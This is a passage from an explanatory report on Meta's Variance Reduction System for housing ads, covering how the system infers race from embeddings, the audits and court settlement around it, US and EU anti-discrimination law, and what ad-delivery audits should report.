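| First batch | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Second batch | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

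If x is the value of a user with pattern X and y that of a user with pattern Y, then

6x + 2y = 2

2x + 6y = −2

The solution is x = 0.5 and y = −0.5. The value of x implies that 75% of users with pattern X have the label "Black", since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The controller will boost the ad for these users, though its data didn't identify any of them as Black.

Real batches contain many different embeddings and vary by chance, so the network needs many batches. With batches of eight randomly mixed users, measuring the difference between X and Y takes about eight times as many impressions as it would with individual labels. The privacy noise raises the number further. Meta has not published its batch size or the amount of noise.

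Timmaraju and colleagues produced the batches in a simulator that reran logged auctions and adjusted bids at random. They kept only the batches in which every adjustment raised a bid. They also entered each batch a second time with all the signs reversed, so that the controller would learn to handle over-served groups equally well.

The controller learns roughly the probability that a user's label belongs to an under-served group minus the probability that it belongs to an over-served one. It is therefore much like the race probes described earlier, except that Meta trained it on BISG totals instead of people's true race. The noise protects Meta's records of who saw an ad, but it doesn't prevent the controller from predicting an individual's likely label.

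### What Meta and its reviewer reported

Meta tested VRS on live housing ads for two weeks. The table shows how much VRS reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10%, counting only ads with at least 300 impressions.

| | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, boosts only | 84% | 51% |
| Simulation, boosts and reductions | 92% | 68% |
| Live test, boosts only | 54% | 30% |
| Live test, boosts and reductions | 76% | 54% |

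These are relative reductions, and Meta's engineers did not publish the underlying shares of ads above the race threshold. If 40% of housing ads had been above it, the best live result would have cut that to about 18%.

VRS worked better for gender than for race in every test. One possible reason is that the embedding contains less information about race. But race would be harder to correct anyway, because it has four groups instead of two and its labels come from BISG with added noise rather than from users.

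The Justice Department and Meta then agreed on targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance is below a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). For example, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share with a race variance of at most 10% had to reach 72.2% by the end of April, 76.1% by the end of August and 81.0% by the end of December. The next table compares the final targets for these larger ads with the results that Guidehouse verified for May to August 2024.

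| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, variance at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met its slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. But about one in seven of the larger ads had a race variance above 10%.

The verification was fairly limited. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and tested Meta's software on artificial data. It found that the privacy noise made little difference on average but could matter a lot for a single ad. When Meta processed the same artificial data 30 times, the measured variance of one ad ranged from 3.1% to 14.1%. Guidehouse also compared Meta's BISG labels with its own, and they matched closely. This shows that Meta applied the method correctly, but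 both sets would be wrong about the same people.

### How wrong labels could mislead the system

VRS can bring its own measure of variance to zero while leaving most of a racial difference in place. In the earlier example of 800 White and 200 Black voters, BISG labels 60% of the Black voters and 15% of the White voters as Black. If these voters are the eligible audience for a housing ad and each sees the same number of ads, the eligible share labelled Black is 24%.

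If delivery follows true race and Black users receive only 10% of impressions, half their share of the audience, then people labelled Black will receive 19.5% of impressions. The measured variance is then 4.5%, so the ad meets even the stricter threshold.

VRS would still adjust delivery to close the gap, but the result depends on what the controller has learned. If it favours people labelled Black whatever their true race, it will raise the labelled share to 24% largely by showing the ad to more White people mislabelled as Black. The true Black share will rise only from 10% to about 11%. If the controller favours Black users whatever their label, the true share will rise to 20%. The measured variance is zero in both cases, so Meta's results and Guidehouse's reports don't show which one occurred.

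### A test with self-reported race

The external evaluation of VRS by Imana and colleagues gives some evidence on this, because it used race as recorded in North Carolina's voter file. The researchers ran two copies of each ad, declaring one a housing ad to switch VRS on. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used other ads: a hair product aimed at Black women, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions.

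The researchers used region as a proxy for race, as earlier audits had, but they targeted the two copies of each ad at separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't compete with each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore have differed between the copies. The researchers also didn't repeat the tests with the regions swapped.

Without VRS, all 18 race tests had a variance above 10%. With VRS, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. Gender variance had less room to improve, since 15 of the 18 gender tests were below 5% even without VRS.

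These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible shares. The researchers used the average audience of the ads with VRS, which was 42% Black, as their baseline. This is somewhat circular, because it guarantees that those ads will be close to the baseline on average. But the baseline seems sound, because the researchers also checked which people on their lists had accounts that Meta could match, and about 43% of those accounts belonged to Black voters.

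The hair-product ad is the most informative. Black users received 60% to 65% of its impressions without VRS and 43% to 44% with it, almost exactly their share of the matched accounts. If BISG mislabels these voters at the rates in the example above, a controller that used only the BISG label would have reached zero measured variance with about 58% of impressions still going to Black users. The actual result is much closer to what a controller using true race would achieve.

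Boosting the ad for people at random would also have moved its audience towards the mix of eligible users, because the extra impressions would not depend on predicted clicks. Neither Meta's tests nor the external evaluation compared VRS with random boosts. But for the hair-product ad, random boosts would have had to supply about nine in ten impressions to bring the Black share down to 44%, so the controller probably distinguished between users.

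### Evidence about the embedding

Together, these results are good evidence for the weakest form of the claim, that an embedding built without protected attributes can contain information about race. The controller substantially shifted delivery between racial groups, with the embedding as its only information about each user.

A controller trained on BISG totals could follow true race more closely than the BISG label if the embedding contained only behaviour, and that behaviour differed by race but not by surname or neighbourhood among people of the same race. A Black user whom BISG labels White would then have an embedding like those of other Black users and get the same boost. The wrong labels would slow training, but they would not make the controller treat mislabelled people differently.

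The embedding probably doesn't meet this condition fully. Timmaraju and colleagues don't state whether they excluded location from its inputs. If they included it, training would have rewarded the controller for learning which neighbourhoods BISG associates with each race. Even if they excluded it, Zang's experiments with Lookalike audiences suggest that behaviour varies with name and neighbourhood within a race. In the external evaluation, Black and White voters also came from different regions, so a tendency to favour one region would have looked like an effect of race.

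VRS is much weaker evidence about ordinary delivery, although Imana, Korolova and Heidemann cite this embedding to support their assumption. Meta rewarded the VRS controller for finding racial differences, but a click model gets no such reward. The success of VRS therefore shows only that the information was available to a model rewarded for finding it.

### What the correction costs

Imana and colleagues report that an ad with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average than the same ad without it, and that the cost of reaching 1,000 different people rose by 12.0%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups compared saw less of it. Making groups more equal without either gaining is called levelling down.

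The higher cost may arise because VRS gives up impressions that an ad would have won easily and buys others that it would have lost, which are probably more expensive. Advertisers can't check this explanation, because Meta doesn't report the adjustments or the price of individual impressions.

As an alternative to VRS, the researchers split the $20 budget equally between four campaigns, aimed at White men, White women, Black men and Black women. In most of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. An equal split doesn't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach, but the results show that a correction can cost less than Meta's.

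In the split campaigns, the researchers knew each person's race from the voter file, an advantage Meta would lack. They suggest that Meta could infer race, as it does for VRS. But splitting a budget requires a label for each person, whereas VRS needs only group totals from BISG. With the North Carolina error rates, about half of the money set aside for Black users would pay for ads to people who are not Black, if impressions cost the same for everyone labeled Black.

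VRS may also do little outside housing. Meta voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads but published no targets for them. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users. That share was much closer to the one without VRS than to the one when the ad was declared as housing.

### What the targets leave out

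The settlement's target is based on impressions, so an ad can meet it without reaching equal numbers of people in each group. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, the ad's variance is zero.

The eligible shares have the same weakness because Meta weights people by how many ads they see. Suppose an audience contains 1,000 Black users who each see 300 ads a month and 1,000 White users who each see 600. The eligible Black share is one third, and an ad has zero variance when White users receive twice as many of its impressions as Black users. Weighting people this way is a weak standard for equal access to housing, though it may be reasonable for a business that sells impressions.

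Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it had 2,000 impressions or two million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, the researchers found that leaving out the 19% of ads with the most impressions, as the 81% target for race would allow, excluded 79% of all impressions. They present this as a loophole in the terms and have no evidence that Meta has used it.

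*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers and regulators based on the same evaluation, adds that VRS does not address discrimination against combinations of groups. For example, an ad could give half its impressions to Black men and half to White women, and none to Black women or White men. If all four groups were equally large in the eligible audience, the ad's variance would be zero for both race and gender. Ebadolahi recommends measuring the number of people reached and forbidding levelling down.

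### After court oversight

The agreement on targets extended the settlement until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS continued after that date. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five compliance reports and ends with a December 2024 revision of the fifth.

Meta still seems to have separate rules for housing ads. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records changes to companies' web pages, has a copy of a Meta help page from 27 August 2026 that offers tips for fixing rejected housing ads. The excerpt does not mention VRS, which Meta could weaken or switch off while keeping its targeting restrictions.

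An outside auditor could check whether VRS is still running by repeating part of the external evaluation. Three pairs of the hair-product ad would cost about $120 at the original budget. If declaring the ad as housing still cuts the Black share of impressions from above 60% to about 44%, some form of the correction is still running. If the declaration makes no difference, Meta has probably switched VRS off or weakened it considerably.

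## What the law makes of delivery that follows race without using it

US discrimination law has two main theories. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, as when a landlord turns applicants away because they are Black. A plaintiff usually has to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification. For example, a landlord who rejects anyone with a gap in employment might be liable if the rule excludes Black applicants at a higher rate and does little to predict who will pay the rent.

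A delivery system with no race field doesn't fit well under either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Intent is hard to prove because the system can treat Black users differently without anyone at the platform deciding that it should. But a model that has learned to predict clicks from signals of race is also hard to call neutral. If those signals matter only because they stand in for race, two people of different races with the same interests will see different ads, much as if someone had looked up their race. If the model responds to each person's own interests, the case looks more like disparate impact, and the argument is about whether relevance justifies the difference. Delivery totals by race look the same in both cases, so an audit of those totals could support either theory without settling which one applies.

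### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

In the leading case on this question, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta over college ads in the District of Columbia's trial court in February 2025. The Center's *Complaint* (2025) draws on the paired-ads experiment with for-profit and public colleges, and alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards White users.

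The complaint pleads both theories. It alleges that Meta decides who sees these ads at least partly by users' "actual or perceived race" or by proxies for it. It also alleges that delivery based on constantly updated user profiles is a neutral practice with a discriminatory effect. The D.C. Human Rights Act has a provision for each theory. One forbids businesses open to the public from denying anyone equal service "wholly or partially" because of actual or perceived race, and the other covers practices that merely have that effect.

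The word "perceived" could matter for a system that infers race. A White man who gets the ads that Black users get, because his browsing resembles theirs, might have a claim based on that word. Whether delivery follows true race or a label would then matter less for liability than for an audit's calculations. No court seems to have decided whether a model's output can count as a perception.

The complaint also casts some doubt on the premise that Meta has no direct data about race. It alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. This allegation doesn't show that the delivery models used the information. Meta stated in 2023 that its delivery algorithms for housing, employment and credit ads do not consider protected characteristics that people report. According to the complaint, Meta has not indicated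 that it will do the same for other ads, which would include college ads.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Equal Rights Center had no standing to sue, that the complaint alleged neither intentional discrimination nor an *unjustified* disparate impact, and that the claims were barred by Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what other people post. In July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected all of these arguments in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

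On Section 230, she reasoned that the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the ads, not from what the colleges had put in them. A California appeals court had earlier reached the same result differently, in a case about women and older people who did not receive some life insurance ads. MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads* reports that the court essentially treated Facebook as a developer of the content. The California case is easier to classify because the plaintiff alleged that the algorithm relied heavily on age and gender themselves.

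The D.C. order does little to clarify whether a system that only behaves as if it knew race falls under disparate treatment or disparate impact. Its passage on disparate impact describes the practice as steering ads to Black users "based upon their actual or perceived race", which is the language of disparate treatment. The court found a sufficient link between the algorithm and the disparity, but didn't discuss whether relevance to users could justify the result. Meta had raised that point by arguing that the alleged impact had not been shown to be unjustified.

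The order is also not a finding that Meta discriminated. At this stage, a court must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they could amount to a violation. The judge noted that a complaint can survive even if success looks "very remote and unlikely", and told Meta to file its answer by 14 August 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing that September, and there appears to have been no ruling on the facts since.

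### Is relevance a defence?

According to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025), Meta's public position is that it gives people the ads most relevant to them and that differences will even out at scale. Brody, who formerly led the plaintiff's legal team, answers with a 1950 Supreme Court ruling on segregated railway dining cars. The railway had pointed to low demand from Black passengers, and the Court replied that it was no answer to a passenger refused service that "on the average, persons like him are served". Brody concludes that a platform can't justify steering by race by saying that fewer people of that race want the product.

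This argument is persuasive if the model responds to race, because it then treats people according to their group's average. It is much weaker if the model responds to each person's own interests. Brody treats it as established that Meta stereotypes its users. The audits make that plausible for some ads, particularly those that differed only in the face shown, but they don't establish it for the college ads.

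The second count in the complaint depends even more on this distinction. It alleges that Meta deceives users by telling them it selects ads by relevance when it also selects them by race. D.C. consumer law doesn't require proof that Meta intended to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled, so this claim avoids the usual difficulty of proving intent. But if delivery followed only individual interests, Meta's description would be broadly accurate, no matter how much the audiences differed by race. To win, the plaintiff would probably need evidence from inside Meta, such as the comparisons of individual predictions described earlier.

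The Justice Department tried to answer the relevance defence in its 2022 housing case. According to the Equal Rights Center's complaint, the department ran 150 housing ads aimed at people who lived near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% White. The Black and White users in the audience were similar in income, age, sex and location, yet the ads for each town went disproportionately to users of that town's majority race. The department alleged that, in further tests, users' "specific, expressed interest" in either town did not drive the difference. This rules out the simplest version of the defence, but the difference could still come from interests that users never stated and a model inferred from their behaviour.

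### Federal enforcement after April 2025

A plaintiff with evidence of unequal delivery can now expect little help from the federal government unless the evidence also shows intent to discriminate. Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The order can't repeal a statute or stop private parties and states from suing, so its effect depends on the statute.

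The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can't undo that ruling, but it can stop bringing such cases and withdraw its rules on how to prove them. In September 2025, it told staff to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations, which define a discriminatory effect, set out what counts as a sufficient justification and determine which side has to prove what. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD leaves the claims to the courts and doesn't call them invalid.

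The deletion was still a proposal in August 2026, when HUD issued a supplementary notice. In it, HUD also proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department had made the same change to its Title VI rules in December 2025. Few claims against an advertising platform would fall under Title VI, but HUD's reasoning could matter to platforms. HUD argues that the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, and that doing so is unlawful discrimination in many cases.

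Meta's Variance Reduction System balances outcomes by estimated race. If courts extended HUD's argument to private companies that correct their ad delivery, the correction could become evidence of disparate treatment. But HUD aims the argument at recipients of federal funds, and Meta built its system under a settlement with the Justice Department. The system could equally help plaintiffs, who can often win a disparate-impact case by identifying a less discriminatory way to achieve the same business purpose. Meta used such an alternative for housing ads until at least mid-2026, with a modest loss of reach.

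The change in credit has gone further. Since 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in an April 2026 final rule stating that the Act does not provide for such liability. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority.

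The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A paired-ads audit produces statistical evidence, so a significant skew in credit ads would not meet that standard by itself.

Several groups have challenged the rule in court (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026), but they didn't ask the judge to suspend it during the case. Written arguments will continue into January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and the rule doesn't affect state laws. The rule therefore matters most for credit cards,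 car loans and other lending not tied to a home.

Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment discrimination statute in 1991, so no agency can remove it. But in September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its offices to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers can still take such claims to court themselves.

A claim against the platform would have been uncertain in two of these areas even before 2025, because the credit law mainly covers lenders and the employment law mainly covers employers and employment agencies. The D.C. case matters partly because it uses a local civil rights law that covers businesses open to the public and concerns education ads, which fall outside all three federal laws.

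### The European Union

EU law applies at an earlier stage, to what a company's data reveal about people. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has read "revealing" broadly. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

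A 2023 ruling on Meta's data collection applies more directly to embeddings. The Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. A BISG-style label would therefore count as sensitive data about a person even if it were wrong. Meta also couldn't avoid the prohibition merely by showing that it never meant its models to learn anyone's ethnicity.

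Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from presenting ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data of this kind. "Profiling" covers automated predictions of a person's interests or behaviour, and "presenting" covers delivery as well as targeting. Unlike the data protection rule, the ban has no exception for users who consent.

The ban's reach is unclear. On a broad reading, a user embedding is sensitive data if someone could deduce ethnicity from it, and the ban would then cover much of behavioural advertising. On a narrower reading, the ban applies only if the platform uses something that reveals ethnicity more directly, such as visits to a site for a particular ethnic community. The 2023 ruling concerned visits to websites and apps related to sensitive topics, so it doesn't settle whether the ban covers an embedding of 2,048 numbers with no readable meaning.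 No court appears to have ruled on such an embedding.

A probe might therefore matter more in Europe than in the United States. In a US court, finding race in an embedding is at most a step towards showing that people were treated unequally. In an EU case, it could be evidence of a violation even if every ad reached all groups equally.

To run a probe, though, the platform needs to know some people's ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They first had to establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes placing targeted job ads, but not housing ads.

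The 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. It kept the test of strict necessity. A platform would now have a clearer legal basis for checking its delivery of housing ads for ethnic bias.

Correcting a bias could be legally harder than measuring it, because the Digital Services Act makes no exception for profiling meant to reduce bias. A European version of Meta's correction, which uses inferred race to learn whose bids to raise, might therefore break that law's ad ban even though the AI Act allowed the measurement behind it. The AI Act's permission is also of little use to outside auditors, because they neither provide nor operate the system. They would need another legal basis, such as the data protection rules for scientific research.

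### What an auditor should report

The legal theories require different evidence, so an audit report should keep the difference in delivery separate from any explanation of it. Paired ads can show that one ad reached a smaller share of Black users than the other, but they seldom support, on their own, the causal claim that the platform steered the ad by race.

For an audit that used inferred race, the result itself needs some explanation. Here is how the worked audit from earlier might appear in a report, where one ad reached too few Black users and the labels came from BISG:

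| What to report | Entry for the worked audit |
|---|---|
| Labels | BISG from surname and address, cut-off 0.5; people below the cut-off excluded |
| Error rates | 50.3% of people labelled Black are not Black; 14.4% of people labelled White are Black |
| Source of the error rates | 100,000 North Carolina voters with self-reported race |
| Skew without correction | 2.2 points, give or take 3 |
| Skew with correction | 6.5 points, give or take 9 |
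| Assumption behind the correction | Among people of the same true race, delivery does not vary with the label |
| Skew if that assumption fails | 0.9 to 6.5 points before allowing for chance, if label and race effects have the same direction |

The auditor should also state that the audit had about a 40% chance of detecting a skew of this size. Otherwise, a company could present "no significant skew" as evidence that there was none, even though the audit would have missed a skew of this size more often than not.

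Reporting the rate at which each ad reached each group also helps, because some legal rules of thumb compare rates. The hiring guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. They were not written for ads, but they show how wrong labels can change the result of a legal comparison. In the worked audit, the first ad reached Black users at 77% of the rate for White users, which is below four fifths, but when users were grouped by BISG label, the figure was 92%, which is above it.

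Imana and colleagues count any Z above 1.64 as statistically significant, whereas US courts have often looked for a difference of two or three standard deviations. A Z of 1.8 would meet the first threshold but not the second, so an audit should report Z itself, not just whether the result was significant.

In the D.C. case, Meta objected that the complaint contained "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in the District had received the ads. The college experiment used voters in North Carolina. The judge didn't need to resolve the objection at that stage, but it will be harder to avoid at trial. An auditor who expects a finding to be used in court should run at least some of the ads where the affected people live, even if that means using inferred race, and measure the error rates of that inference there too.

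Finally, the auditor should publish the number of viewers under each label for both ads, separately for each run. Anyone who later obtains better estimates of the error rates, or evidence that delivery follows neighbourhood, can then recalculate the skew without buying the ads again.
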